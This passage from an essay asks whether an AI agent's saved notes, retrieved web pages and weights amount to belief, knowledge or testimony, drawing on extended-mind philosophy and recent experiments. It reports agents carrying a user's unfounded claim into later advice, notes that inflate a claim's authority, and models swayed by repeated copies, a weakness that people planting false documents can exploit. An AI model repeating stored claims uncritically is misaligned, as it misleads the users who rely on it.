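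Keeping saved notes available and easy to access is a practical problem, and engineers have made progress on it. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) had a user state five requirements for a trip early in a conversation and ask for them at the end. The model could see only the last four messages. Four models recalled none of the requirements without help, but averaged between 3.6 and 4.8 out of five when they had tools for saving and searching notes. The agents saved as many as 17 items, including several versions of the same requirement, but searched only once per run and got at most eight results. The store never lost a note, and every requirement the agents missed was in it but not among the search results. When the researchers added software that blocked duplicate notes, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

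Khan and Lipizzi interpret the first two conditions largely as requiring speed. A store inside the agent's own program returns results in about 0.1 milliseconds and a remote one in about 110, while a step of reasoning takes around a second. In a second experiment, agents sorted security alerts, 12 of which repeated earlier ones, and could spend only 100 milliseconds per turn checking a store for duplicates. They investigated no duplicates with the fast store and an average of 7.2 with the slow one. The time limit explains much of this difference, since no check of the slow store finished within it. Speed can't be essential for standing belief, because Otto takes seconds to find a page in his notebook. Khan and Lipizzi accept this and class the notebook as long-term memory, not working memory. They add that speed only makes a store eligible to be part of the agent, and that the surrounding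 software must ensure the agent consults the store and acts on the result.

A simpler way to make sure the model consults its notes is to include them in its context every time. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an agent system that inserts an index of saved memories into the context at each model call. The index has its own heading, separate from the agent's fixed role and the current task, so the model can tell saved memories from the rest of its instructions.

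An earlier design used saved vectors instead of having the model read retrieved text. Klett and Ahle (2024), in *Extended Mind Transformers*, named their models after Clark and Chalmers's paper and adopted its rule that external information must be "constantly and immediately accessible". Their software runs a document through the network in advance and saves the internal vectors this produces. As the model later generates each word, most of its layers fetch the saved vectors that best match what they are processing. Results were much worse when only the last half or third of the layers could do this. To make sure that answers came from the documents and not the weights, Klett and Ahle altered facts in Wikipedia articles, such as a songwriter's name. With ordinary retrieval added, their largest model answered 50 to 59% of the questions correctly, depending on article length, compared with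 43 to 52% for GPT-4.

This design is closer to Diva's circuit than to Otto's notebook, because the stored information reaches the network's layers without first appearing as text, whereas Otto has to look at the page. But a document stored this way would still contain someone else's claims, so it would fail the past-endorsement criterion, as the company database does. It would also be hard for people to check. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps its memory in text files, predicts that readable memory will remain valuable partly because people can inspect and edit it.

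### Whether a note records the agent's own endorsement

Agents often treat their saved notes as true. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested sixteen models on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user made a claim in one chat, and the agent answered three neutral questions in a new session, with only its notes carried over. One user insisted that discarding belongings is never correct and asked for a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". In the next session, a request for a client's decluttering guide didn't mention the method, but the agent still told the client to use it to catalogue every item.

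When agents had saved the claim, their later answers relied on it 68.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they had not. This gap probably overstates the effect of the notes, because an agent that found a claim convincing may have been more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But the notes do seem to have some effect, because when the researchers edited one model's stored notes, the rate fell from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in another. The rate also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 relied on the users' claims 71% and 53% of the time in the two frameworks, while the newer GPT-6 Sol did so 15% and 13% of the time.

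Trusting a saved note when reading it is not the same as having endorsed its content in the past, and saved notes often misrepresent the conversations they came from. Mao and colleagues found that in 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. One of the frameworks also rewrites saved entries in the background. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an assistant proposes an arrangement and the memory software stores the same instruction whether or not the user agrees, so a later session would treat a rejected suggestion as settled.

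It would help if each note stated who made a claim, when, and whether anyone checked it. But the instructions for the memory files in *Is this machine playing?* forbid dates and references to sessions, even on entries marked as verified. This rule may keep notes tidy, but a note reading "museum open until nine, verified" is of little use in a later session, when the agent can't tell whether the hours have changed.

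Even with perfect records, it is unclear whether the agent that reads a note is the one that wrote it. Suppose an assistant checks a museum's page on Monday, saves the closing time, and reads the note in a new conversation on Tuesday. If the agent is the model alone, the same agent wrote and read the note, because the weights are the same. But those weights also run in many other people's conversations, and a note saved in any of them would equally count as the agent's own. If the agent is the model with its current context, Monday's agent ended with Monday's conversation, and Tuesday's agent is relying on what an earlier agent wrote.

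A third answer is that the agent is what persists. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as a stored identity, a memory and software, and treat the language model as a replaceable part. They moved one agent from Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to Anthropic's Claude while keeping its identity, memory and task history. On their definition, Monday's note is the agent's own even if a different company's model reads it on Tuesday. If someone copies the agent to two servers, both copies inherit the note, and a further rule must determine which may continue as the original.

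Zhao and Zhao use "identity" in a functional sense and make no claim about persons or consciousness. Zhou and colleagues also avoid committing to the stronger claims of the extended mind thesis, and treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice. Such definitions are useful to engineers, but they can't show that a memory store belongs to a mind. Zhao and Zhao include the memory in the agent from the start, whereas Clark and Chalmers had to argue that the notebook was part of Otto, whose identity was never in doubt.

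Past endorsement was meant to tie an entry to an earlier judgement, so that Otto's notebook contains what he accepted and not whatever someone happened to write in it. This makes it less important whether Monday's agent and Tuesday's are the same. Monday's note is tied to an earlier judgement if the assistant found the hours on the official page and recorded them accurately with the date. The note lacks that tie if the software saved a user's guess as fact, even if the agent is the same on both days.

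## Whether a search-enabled model knows everything it could look up

Past endorsement, the condition that Otto once consciously accepted what his notebook contains, also limits how many beliefs the extended mind argument attributes to him. Without some limit, owning a reference work might be enough to know everything in it, a problem called *cognitive bloat*. Smart (2017) recalls in *Extended Cognition and the Internet* that Clark saw little value in a theory that credited him with every fact in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* because he had bought it and kept it in his garage. A language model with web search can look up far more than an encyclopaedia contains. If a saved note can be one of its beliefs, perhaps it already knows the opening hours of every museum with a website.

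### Laura and Wikipedia

Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, describes Laura, who automatically opens Wikipedia whenever she can't remember a basic fact. Her phone is always with her, and she finds a birth date or a city's population in seconds. She accepts what she reads without checking it, since she rightly considers Wikipedia more reliable on such matters than her own memory. She therefore meets the conditions of availability, easy access and automatic endorsement. If these are enough for standing belief, Laura has millions of unexpected beliefs, including beliefs about the birth dates of Moroccan politicians and the coordinates of villages in southern Indonesia. Most of the entries are true and come from a reliable source, so she would seem to know these things too.

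Critics of the extended mind can use the case as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. They can argue that nobody knows as much as a search-enabled model could look up, so a view that implies the model knows all of it must be wrong.

A defender might reply that a phone is not like a notebook, so Ludwig gives Otto a phone. Otto discovers that typing "MoMA New York" brings up the museum's address faster and more reliably than leafing through his notebook, so he throws the notebook away. It would be strange to say that he thereby forgot where the museum is. The one obvious difference is that Otto wrote the notebook but not Google's database, and of the four conditions, only past endorsement reflects this difference.

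### Ways to stop the explosion

The simplest remedy is to require past endorsement. Ludwig replies with a case in which Laura is a keen Wikipedia editor who updates hundreds of articles at a time and doesn't remember which ones. She has updated the population of Tijuana but not that of Guadalajara. If past endorsement is necessary, she knows the first figure but not the second, although she looks both up in the same way and trusts them equally. Ludwig also imagines a twin Laura on a duplicate Earth, where the Guadalajara figure was out of date and the twin corrected it. When the two women later look up the city, their situations differ only in the history of the entry. Clark and Chalmers called their view *active* externalism because the outside resource plays an active role in present cognition. A condition that depends only on the past conflicts with that idea.

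Someone could still hold that belief requires both the right function and the right history, just as biologists often define species partly by ancestry. Ludwig answers that shared ancestry explains much about how organisms differ, whereas it is hard to see what a psychologist would gain by saying that Laura knows about Tijuana but not Guadalajara. Ludwig's answer seems right for belief. An entry's history does matter to knowledge, as the case of the prankster and Otto's notebook showed, but the relevant history is whether someone competent checked the figure, and that person need not have been Laura.

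Past endorsement might not prevent bloat. Wikforss (2014), in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, takes up Katalin Farkas's example of Lotte, who has downloaded a searchable history in 37 volumes from a source she trusts completely. Downloading it does not seem to have made her a historian. Wikforss points out that if Lotte spent a year reading all 37 volumes and consciously accepting every sentence, she would satisfy the past-endorsement condition for all of it, including the parts she had since forgotten. An AI agent could process a million pages overnight and mark each one as accepted.

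Requiring facts to be easier to access does not solve the problem either. Smart argued in 2012 that web pages are a poor substitute for memory because the reader has to search through a lot of irrelevant text. Ludwig accepts this for some facts. Laura would have to scroll through a long article to learn that Charles Darwin became Secretary of the Geological Society in 1838, so she does not already believe it. But Darwin's birth date is in the first sentence, and counting only facts that are as easy to find still leaves her with millions of beliefs. Smart objects that a fact's position on a page changes as people edit the article or view it on different devices, but he adds that a voice assistant can give the birth date directly.

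Language models make this remedy weaker still. A model can read a long article in seconds, so the 1838 appointment is nearly as accessible to it as the birth date. Anyone who relies on slow access to limit the number of beliefs now has to explain why better software would not give a system, or Laura herself, many more beliefs.

Wikforss proposes to stop the explosion of knowledge by denying that such stored information is believed. She accepts Clark and Chalmers's functionalism, but argues that the role of belief in everyday explanations of thought and action demands much more than their four conditions. Beliefs combine directly with other beliefs and with desires, and they respond to evidence. The Museum of Modern Art once moved temporarily to Queens. When Inga hears of the move, she stops believing that the museum is on 53rd Street, and she also stops believing that it is in Manhattan.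 When Otto hears of it, his notebook entry stays the same until he decides to change it. In the meantime, if the entry is one of his beliefs, he believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it isn't. Lotte might similarly think that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1096 while her download gives the correct date, 1066. Ordinary people contradict themselves too, but usually because of distraction, repression or self-deception. Lotte has suffered none of these, and she counts as irrational only because the theory treats the contents of her download as her beliefs.

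This stops the bloat, but it also excludes Otto's notebook, the case that the extended mind argument was meant to establish. Wikforss accepts that result, though she allows that some future device might interact with a person's other beliefs closely enough to hold some of that person's beliefs. In *Extended Knowledge Overextended?*, Pedersen and Bjerring (2021) treat this possibility as a reason to doubt her solution, because it makes the solution depend on the current state of technology. If devices became seamlessly integrated with people's memory, the bloat would be much harder to prevent.

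The open web clearly fails Wikforss's test for a language model. If a guidebook site lists a museum's closing time as six and the official site lists it as nine, a model that believed everything it could find would believe both. A page also has no effect on the model's output until something fetches it. The saved vectors in Klett and Ahle's models come closer to passing, but new evidence would not change them.

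Another response accepts that Laura has the beliefs but denies that they are knowledge. This response can't rest on reliability, because the examples assume reliable sources. Duncan Pritchard, whom Wikforss discusses, holds that knowledge requires a true belief to come from the person's own cognitive ability, for which she must take some responsibility. Otto meets this condition because he deliberately set up his notebook and looks after it, while someone unknowingly fitted with a reliable device would not. Wikforss replies that Lotte could be just as responsible as Otto, interviewing experts to find the best history and making sure she always had it with her, and still not seem to know everything in it.

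Smart raises a different problem for the same approach. Laura's abilities usually had nothing to do with getting the facts into Wikipedia, so they cannot explain why her supposed standing beliefs are true. Her abilities do matter when she looks something up and judges whether to accept it, but she then gains an occurrent belief in her own head, which need not be called extended. This argument sensibly implies that if the system in the museum example knows the closing time at all, it came to know it when it fetched the page.

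One can also accept the explosion of knowledge, which Ludwig thinks may be less absurd than it appears. Phones have changed how people handle information, and perhaps Laura does know the population of every major city. She still would not *understand* Mexico's demography, because piecing together its causes and effects from online sources would take too much time and effort to meet the easy-access condition. Bjerring and Pedersen earlier described such a person as having "restricted omniscience", or nearly complete knowledge of one narrow subject, such as past winners of the Academy Awards.

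Ludwig's limit is harder to defend for a system that can read and compare fifty articles while the user waits. Perhaps understanding requires more than access to an explanation, but then the same may be true of knowledge, and Ludwig would need a new reason to treat the two differently. Accepting the explosion also removes a useful distinction. A travel company choosing between two assistants would want to know which one has the museum's hours and which one would have to look them up, but a theory that accepts the explosion counts both as already knowing them.

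### Having a belief and being disposed to form one

The travel company needs to distinguish a *dispositional belief*, another name for a standing belief, from a *disposition to believe*. Wikforss takes this distinction from Brie Gertler and uses it to explain what is wrong with Otto's case. Otto may well be disposed to believe whatever his notebook contains, but that doesn't mean he believes it already. Similarly, someone sitting in a room with her eyes closed is disposed to believe that the wallpaper is green, because she would believe it if she looked, but she has no belief about the wallpaper yet.

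Knowing a fact and being able to look it up are easy to confuse because both can produce the same answer to a direct question. The difference matters when a task depends on the fact but nobody asks about it. Suppose a user wants a plan for dinner followed by a museum visit. If the museum's closing time is in the model's weights or context, it can affect the plan without a search, for example by moving dinner later or putting the museum first. If the closing time is only on the web, it affects the plan only if the model searches for it first. A model that doesn't search may send the user to a closed museum, even though it would have answered correctly if asked about the hours.

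If the museum changes the opening hours on its website at noon, the answer that the system would give also changes at noon, although nothing has happened inside the system. On the extended view, the system has dropped one belief and acquired another. It is simpler to say that the system is generally disposed to accept what official museum websites state about their hours. This disposition explains its behaviour before and after noon, as well as what it would do for thousands of other museums, so attributing millions of separate beliefs to the system adds nothing to the explanation.

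The distinction is less sharp for a deployed system that searches its own database before every reply. The closing time would then affect the evening plan without anyone asking about it, much as a belief does. An observer who applied Chalmers's test for quasi-belief could reasonably say that the whole system quasi-believes the contents of the database. It would be difficult to say which contents, though, because a search does not find every entry.

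### How many entries a system knows

Suppose a database holds the correct closing times of a million museums, with one entry for each. The retriever finds the right entry for 90% of the museums when users name the museum and ask what time it closes tonight. It finds only 60% when they ask whether they can still see the museum's best-known exhibit at half past eight, because that question shares fewer words with the entry. These percentages are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any real system.

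| An entry counts as known if the retriever finds it with … | Number known |
|---|---|
| the first phrasing | 900,000 |
| the second phrasing | 600,000 |
| at least one of the two | 900,000 to 1,000,000 |
| both | 500,000 to 600,000 |

The last two rows are ranges because the success rates do not determine how far the two groups of entries overlap. If every entry found with the second phrasing is also found with the first, 600,000 entries pass both tests. At least 500,000 must pass both, because 900,000 and 600,000 add up to 500,000 more than the number of entries in the database.

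More phrasings widen the gap between the entries found with every phrasing and those found with at least one. If each of ten phrasings finds 90% of the million entries, the number found with all ten could be anywhere from zero, if each phrasing misses a different 100,000, to 900,000, if they all miss the same ones. If the failures were independent, about 349,000 entries (0.9<sup>10</sup> × 1,000,000) would be found with all ten, and almost every entry would be found with at least one. Real failures probably overlap more than that, since an entry with an unusual or misspelt name is likely to be hard to find however the user asks.

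The count also depends on the retriever. If engineers install a better embedding model and the first phrasing now finds 95%, the system gains 50,000 pieces of knowledge by that measure, although nobody has added or corrected an entry. Splitting the documents differently can have the same effect, as Digital Andy's trouble with Clark's cat showed. When the search fails, the system may refuse to answer or answer from its weights, but the correct entry plays no part in either case.

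Public search services vary in similar ways. Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, put ten history questions to Google, Microsoft's Bing and Apple's Siri. Google gave a clear, correct answer to all ten, Bing to nine and Siri to six. The remaining responses were unclear, though not necessarily wrong. Ten questions are far too few to rank the services, but they show that a fact can be easy to get from one service and not from another. Results also change over time. Around 2016, the philosopher Michael Lynch asked Google what happened to the dinosaurs and got a creationist passage about the Bible. Smart and Clowes asked the same question in October 2020 and got a passage about the extinction 65.5 million years ago. They suspect that Google had changed its algorithms or its data.

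A defender of extended belief can reply that every disposition depends on conditions. Corina can run a six-minute mile even though she can't in deep snow. Likewise, an entry might count as known if the retriever finds it with most of the phrasings that ordinary users would choose. The rule is reasonable, but someone has to choose the phrasings and define "most", and the table shows that these choices can change the total by hundreds of thousands. For practical purposes, a success rate for each kind of question is more informative than any single count of what the system knows.

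Parametric memory has some of the same problems. Whether the model behind Digital Andy "knew" who Otto was without retrieval depended on the prompt, although the weights were the same each time. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that stronger models are more consistent, but their questions tested judgements under uncertainty, not recall of facts. Human memory also depends on cues. A person may fail to recall a neighbour's name at a party and remember it on the way home, and we would still say she knew it all along.

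If dependence on cues doesn't disqualify human memory, it can't by itself disqualify the weights or a database. The better reason for treating the weights differently from the web is that what the weights encode can affect an answer or a plan without a search. But the weights also do badly by Wikforss's full standard. A model told today that the museum now closes at six can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its weights still encode nine o'clock, so a new conversation starts with the old closing time. Inga would have changed her mind permanently. Wikforss counts even delusions as beliefs if they respond to some evidence and lead to some further conclusions, so the weights might pass a relaxed version of her test. A web page that no one has fetched would fail even the relaxed version, because it doesn't interact with the model at all.

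### How well people track the difference

People who search the web do not always keep track of what they know without it. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on this, which Carter and Gordon (2017) summarise in *What is Google Doing to Us?* In the basic design, some participants searched online for explanations and others did not, and then everyone rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics. In the first two experiments, those who had searched rated themselves higher. The same happened in a third, which controlled for the time spent, the content read and features of the search. In three more, neither general overconfidence nor a different idea of what counts as knowledge "in the head" accounted for the result. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own.

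The experiments did not test whether participants could answer the questions, so they show that one group gave higher ratings but not how far either group was wrong. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, also measured performance. They had 166 people write explanations of things such as how tornadoes form and why Swiss cheese has holes, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and independent raters scored the answers on a similar scale. Before writing, people overestimated their answers by an average of 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. After writing, they overestimated them by 0.55 and 0.25.

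These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation or less, and statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Participants with internet access rated answers they could research, not what they could explain unaided, so the study supports a link between searching and overconfidence but does not repeat Fisher's central result. Overconfidence fell when Mattes and Pieschl showed participants the scoring criteria, which suggests that some of it came from not knowing what a good answer required.

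Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, report results closer to the original finding. Across four experiments, people who searched for explanations rated their own explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, participants who saw a list of search results with short previews before reading, but did not search themselves, were as confident as those who had searched. Seeing part of the text beforehand may make it feel familiar. If so, the effect has less to do with merging one's mind with the internet than with a long-known memory illusion. In the first of three further studies, Flanagin and Lew (2023) found qualified support for a related explanation, that easily processed information raises people's opinion of their own abilities.

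In a study by Adrian Ward, described in The Psychologist, participants answered ten general knowledge questions. Those who used Google became more confident in both their own memory and their ability to find information. But they also answered more questions correctly, which alone might have raised their confidence.

Carter and Gordon point out that calling this a mistake assumes that personal knowledge is in the head. If minds extend into phones, some people who seem to confuse access with knowledge may be right. This defence does not explain the difference between Fisher's two groups. Presumably both groups had much the same access to the internet in their daily lives, so on the extended view they had much the same knowledge. A few minutes of searching on another subject should not have changed how much either group knew about the new topics, wherever that knowledge was.

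## Retrieved documents as testimony

A model gets no belief from a museum's web page that nobody has fetched, but once the page is in its context, the model may learn the closing time from it. Proponents of the extended mind argument would compare this with remembering. It also resembles phoning the museum and believing the receptionist. The caller learns the hours from *testimony*, which in philosophy means what any speaker or author asserts, not only what a witness says in court.

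### Why reading may not be remembering

Someone who prefers the comparison with the phone call can argue as follows:

1. A mind normally accepts automatically what it retrieves from its own memory.
2. A retrieved document is the word of another author.
3. A reader should scrutinise another author's word before accepting it.
4. So a model that reads a retrieved document as it should is not remembering.
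5. Learning something by accepting another author's word is learning from testimony.
6. So a model that learns something from a retrieved document learns it from testimony.

Automatic acceptance is one of the integration conditions, and most remembering meets it, although people sometimes doubt a memory. Step 4 concerns how a model *should* read, so it doesn't cover a model that accepts every page immediately. But such a model would still be relying on what other people say. The conclusion about testimony therefore depends only on the claims about authorship, and would hold even if readers had no duty to scrutinise anything.

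The argument works best for the museum's own web page. The staff wrote it and present nine as the closing time, and a reader has reason to check that the page is current and belongs to the right museum. If a guidebook site copied the hours from that page, a model reading the guidebook is at the end of a chain of testimony, and a user who believes the model's answer extends the chain. Many philosophers hold that a hearer can learn a fact from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some of them require this only of the first speaker in the chain, who must know the fact in some way other than testimony. The manager who set the hours meets that requirement.

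Suppose a tour operator keeps a database of closing times that its staff typed in. If the knower is the model alone, an entry is another author's word, but if the knower is the company, the database is its own record and consulting it is closer to remembering. Staff may also have checked each entry before saving it, in which case it isn't careless for a model to accept entries automatically.

A model's own old notes need scrutiny even though the model wrote them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes Christopher Green's argument that we can turn any memory into testimony by treating the earlier self as a different person who left a message. Green thinks this redescription should not affect whether the resulting belief is knowledge. A critic can answer that relying on one's own earlier work differs in kind from relying on someone else's. On either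 view the notes can mislead, because agents often record a user's claim with more authority than the user gave it, as Mao and colleagues found.

A sensor log fits the argument worst. Suppose a device records that the museum's door locked at 21:04. A reader should check that the device's clock is right, but the device can't lie, and no one is telling the reader anything. Green argues that machines can testify, citing a computer-generated call from a credit card company about suspicious activity. The customer surely learns something, and the call may sound just like one from a person. Opponents reply that testimony is a speech act, which a machine that knows nothing can't perform. The call is a better candidate for testimony than the door log, because the company uses it to tell customers something, whereas the log works like a thermometer. A single deployed system may use all four kinds of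 source, so retrieval isn't a single way of coming to know things.

### Whether a hearer needs reasons to trust

Philosophers disagree about whether readers should scrutinise other people's word. David Hume thought we rightly believe witnesses only because experience has shown that their reports are usually true. Thomas Reid replied that children rightly trust people before they have any such experience.

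Tyler Burge is the best-known modern defender of Reid's side. His Acceptance Principle, as formulated in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2018), says that a person is entitled to accept a proposition that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources aim at truth: "Intelligible affirmation is the face of reason; reason is a guide to truth." Graham explains that Burge prefers "presented as true" to "asserted" because he has a broad class of speech acts in mind. That class would plausibly include a bare "21:00" that an employee typed into a database.

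Critics object that a rational source can still work badly, or work in conditions where it usually goes wrong. Text on the web can also now be produced by software without any person having judged it to be true, so intelligibility is a weaker sign of a rational source than it was when Burge wrote in 1993.

C. A. J. Coady reached a similar conclusion from the way people interpret language. To understand Martians, we would have to match their words to the things around them, which works only if they mostly say true things. So testimony we can interpret must be generally reliable. Graham objects that honest speakers with poor memories or eyesight might understand one another well and still be mostly wrong about things beyond their immediate surroundings. Even if Coady is right, his argument supports trust in speakers as a group and gives no particular reason to trust a guidebook site.

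On either version of default trust, a model needs no evidence that the museum's site is reliable. It must still respond to *defeaters*, which are reasons to think a statement is false or its source untrustworthy, such as a banner reading "winter hours" in July. Some defenders add that the hearer must watch for defeaters. If default trust is correct, people may accept testimony almost as readily as memories, so automatic acceptance no longer distinguishes testimony from memory.

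Elizabeth Fricker considers this a licence for gullibility, since it would allow someone to believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counted against him. On her view, an adult listener needs positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*). The listener must also monitor the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. Critics answer that people are poor at spotting false statements, so this standard would leave them with much less knowledge than they think they have.

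The standard is even harder for a language model to meet. Almost everything in its weights comes from text that people wrote, so its reasons for trusting museum websites are themselves testimony. James Van Cleve defends human trust in testimony by pointing out that he has personally confirmed thousands of things people told him, including that there was beer in the fridge. A model on its own cannot make such checks. A deployed system could record how often each site's hours proved right, but if customers supplied the corrections, the record would be testimony too, unless someone or something checked whether the museums were open.

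Fricker makes an exception for young children, who have had no chance to build up such reasons. Sanford Goldberg explains children's knowledge differently, in a way that suits software better. He argues that children can learn from what they hear partly because reliable adults keep bad information away from them, so whether a child's belief is knowledge depends partly on other people's thinking. Search engines that demote unreliable sites may play the same role for a model as these adults do for a child.

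Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position. She imagines finding a diary dropped by aliens that seems to be written in English and says tigers ate some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but believing it would be irrational, so Lackey rejects default trust. She also thinks a traveller can learn the way to her hotel from a stranger about whom she knows next to nothing, which is hard to explain on Fricker's standard. For Lackey, the hearer needs only enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. For the museum question, an official web address and a current date might be reason enough, but the museum must also keep its page accurate.

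Two of Lackey's other cases bear on models. Stella, a teacher who rejects evolution, teaches it accurately from the textbook, and Lackey argues that her pupils learn it even though Stella doesn't believe it. If so, a page can pass on knowledge even if no one responsible for it holds the relevant belief. In the other case, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin told him. Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, but Quinn doesn't know this, because he would have believed Kevin despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying. A model that repeated whatever it retrieved would be in Quinn's position even if every page were accurate.

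The *assurance view* would exclude most retrieved text from testimony. It holds that a speaker gives a hearer a special reason to believe by addressing her and vouching for what he says. The museum wrote its page for visitors, so a company's software is something like an eavesdropper. Lackey points out that an eavesdropper who knows as much about the speaker as the intended hearer seems just as well placed to learn from what he says. So the assurance view gives little reason to deny that the model can learn the museum's hours.

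### Treating the document as evidence

A system could also use a document without trusting anyone. A reader can draw conclusions from a page as a trace, just as a fingerprint shows that someone was in a shop, whatever he intended. Fricker's hearer also infers that a statement is true from the fact that someone made it, but her inference depends on the speaker's honesty and competence. Treating documents purely as evidence also works for the door log, and even for documents that nobody should believe, such as an out-of-date leaflet, which is good evidence of when the museum used to close.

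This approach shows how much each extra document should count. Suppose the museum closes at either six or nine, the system starts with even odds, and each guidebook site gives the right time 80% of the time. If one site gives nine, the odds of nine become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second site that also gives nine raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, if it researched the hours independently, but leaves them at 4 to 1 if it copied the first. Human testimony works the same way, since a rumour gains no support when someone just repeats it.

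To weigh documents this way, a system needs some idea of how often such documents are right and which ones were copied from others. This approach doesn't require deciding whether a database entry or a sensor reading counts as testimony, but the system must still be able to tell good sources from bad ones.

### How models choose between conflicting documents

Experiments can show whether models resemble Quinn. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and products, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The tables in each of the 7,440 pairs differed in one attribute, such as a person's nationality. They first measured how likely a model was to pick each answer with no source named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

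All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This already makes them unlike Quinn, who pays no attention to such things. But the facts were invented, so neither table was correct, and the experiment can't show that the ranking leads models to the truth.

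The ranking was also easy to overturn. When the researchers showed a government agency's table once and a single social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured the repeated table. The average shift was 30 points, almost as large as the 34 points when the two copies came from different users. But when one table carried the names of two users who agreed, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government's answer. The models responded much more to the number of copies than to the number of witnesses, which is the wrong way round on every account of testimony or evidence. People make a related mistake when a claim seems more accurate to them because they have heard it before. This weakness in the models helps people who deliberately publish false documents for AI systems to find.

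Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79%. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of about 20% or less, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

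Fricker's standard requires an assessment of the speaker, but the models' answers about credibility sometimes conflicted with their choices. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer was the opposite of the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables. The main experiments required models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two letters without step-by-step reasoning. Newer models that reason before answering may do better.

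Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions, each with about nine pages from Google Search, and had experts label how the pages disagreed, if they did. The right response depends on the kind of disagreement. If some pages are out of date, the answer should follow the newer ones; if experts disagree on the question, it should present both sides; if the pages agree, it should be direct. With ordinary instructions, models responded in the right way 59 to 68% of the time. When a question had a single correct answer, 87 to 92% of responses included it, so the models mishandled disagreement more often than they missed the answer.

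Telling the models what kind of disagreement they faced raised their scores by about 24 points on average, so they could often respond well but failed to recognise which response suited the pages. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering, handled conflicting opinions properly in only 36% of cases, but in 73% when it first had to classify the disagreement itself. On disagreements involving outdated or false information, which matter most for opening hours, it scored 74%, and telling it the type raised this only to 80%. Another language model graded the responses and matched human judgements in 89% of a sample, so small differences in score mean little.

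Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues think this is because search engines rank unreliable pages lower, which is the protective role that Goldberg gives to parents. With only five such questions, their test provides little evidence about how well the models resist false pages by themselves.

Augenstein reports which features of real documents made models more likely to use them when checking claims. Fact-checking pages had a strong influence, probably because they are assertive and to the point. Whether a document referred to outside sources made little difference. A careful reader would count such references in a document's favour, whereas any author can easily adopt an assertive tone.

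### How models choose between documents and memory

A document may also contradict the weights, as when the museum has changed its hours since training. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for whatever inside a network tips the balance. As a network processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these numbers at one layer when four models read a question alone, such as one about the capital of France, and again when a false statement came first, such as that the capital is Lyon. The difference between the averages is a *direction*, *v*. They then altered the model's state as it processed new conflicts:

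*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards the answer in its weights, and a negative α pushes it towards the answer in the document. In one set of cases where the two answers conflicted, the unaltered models gave the document's answer 37 to 53% of the time and the answer in their weights 33 to 47% of the time. A positive α raised the share of answers from the weights to between 55 and 81%, and a negative α raised the share from the document to between 56 and 65%.

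The unaltered models deferred selectively. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the document 49% of the time when the contextual evidence was weakest and 74% when it was strongest. It also followed the document on 64% of hard questions but only 46% of easy ones. It is sensible to defer more when one's own memory is weaker, though the documents here were wrong.

The direction seems to control how much a model defers to the context rather than how well it chooses what to believe. Pushing the model towards the context raised scores by 5 to 20 points on a test where the documents are deliberately false and the model scores by following them. The gain was only 1 to 2.5 points on a test with long, stale or partly relevant passages, where the model has to judge what to use. Lou and colleagues call the direction useful for control but not a full account of how models select knowledge.

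Altering a feature of a model's internal state can change its answer even if that feature doesn't cause the model's ordinary choices. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested for ordinary causes using naturally arising variation. They gave models the same false claim with different degrees of authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time. They used prompts with true claims to identify a direction associated with authority, then swapped only the values along this direction between the prompts in each pair, at eight layers of the network.

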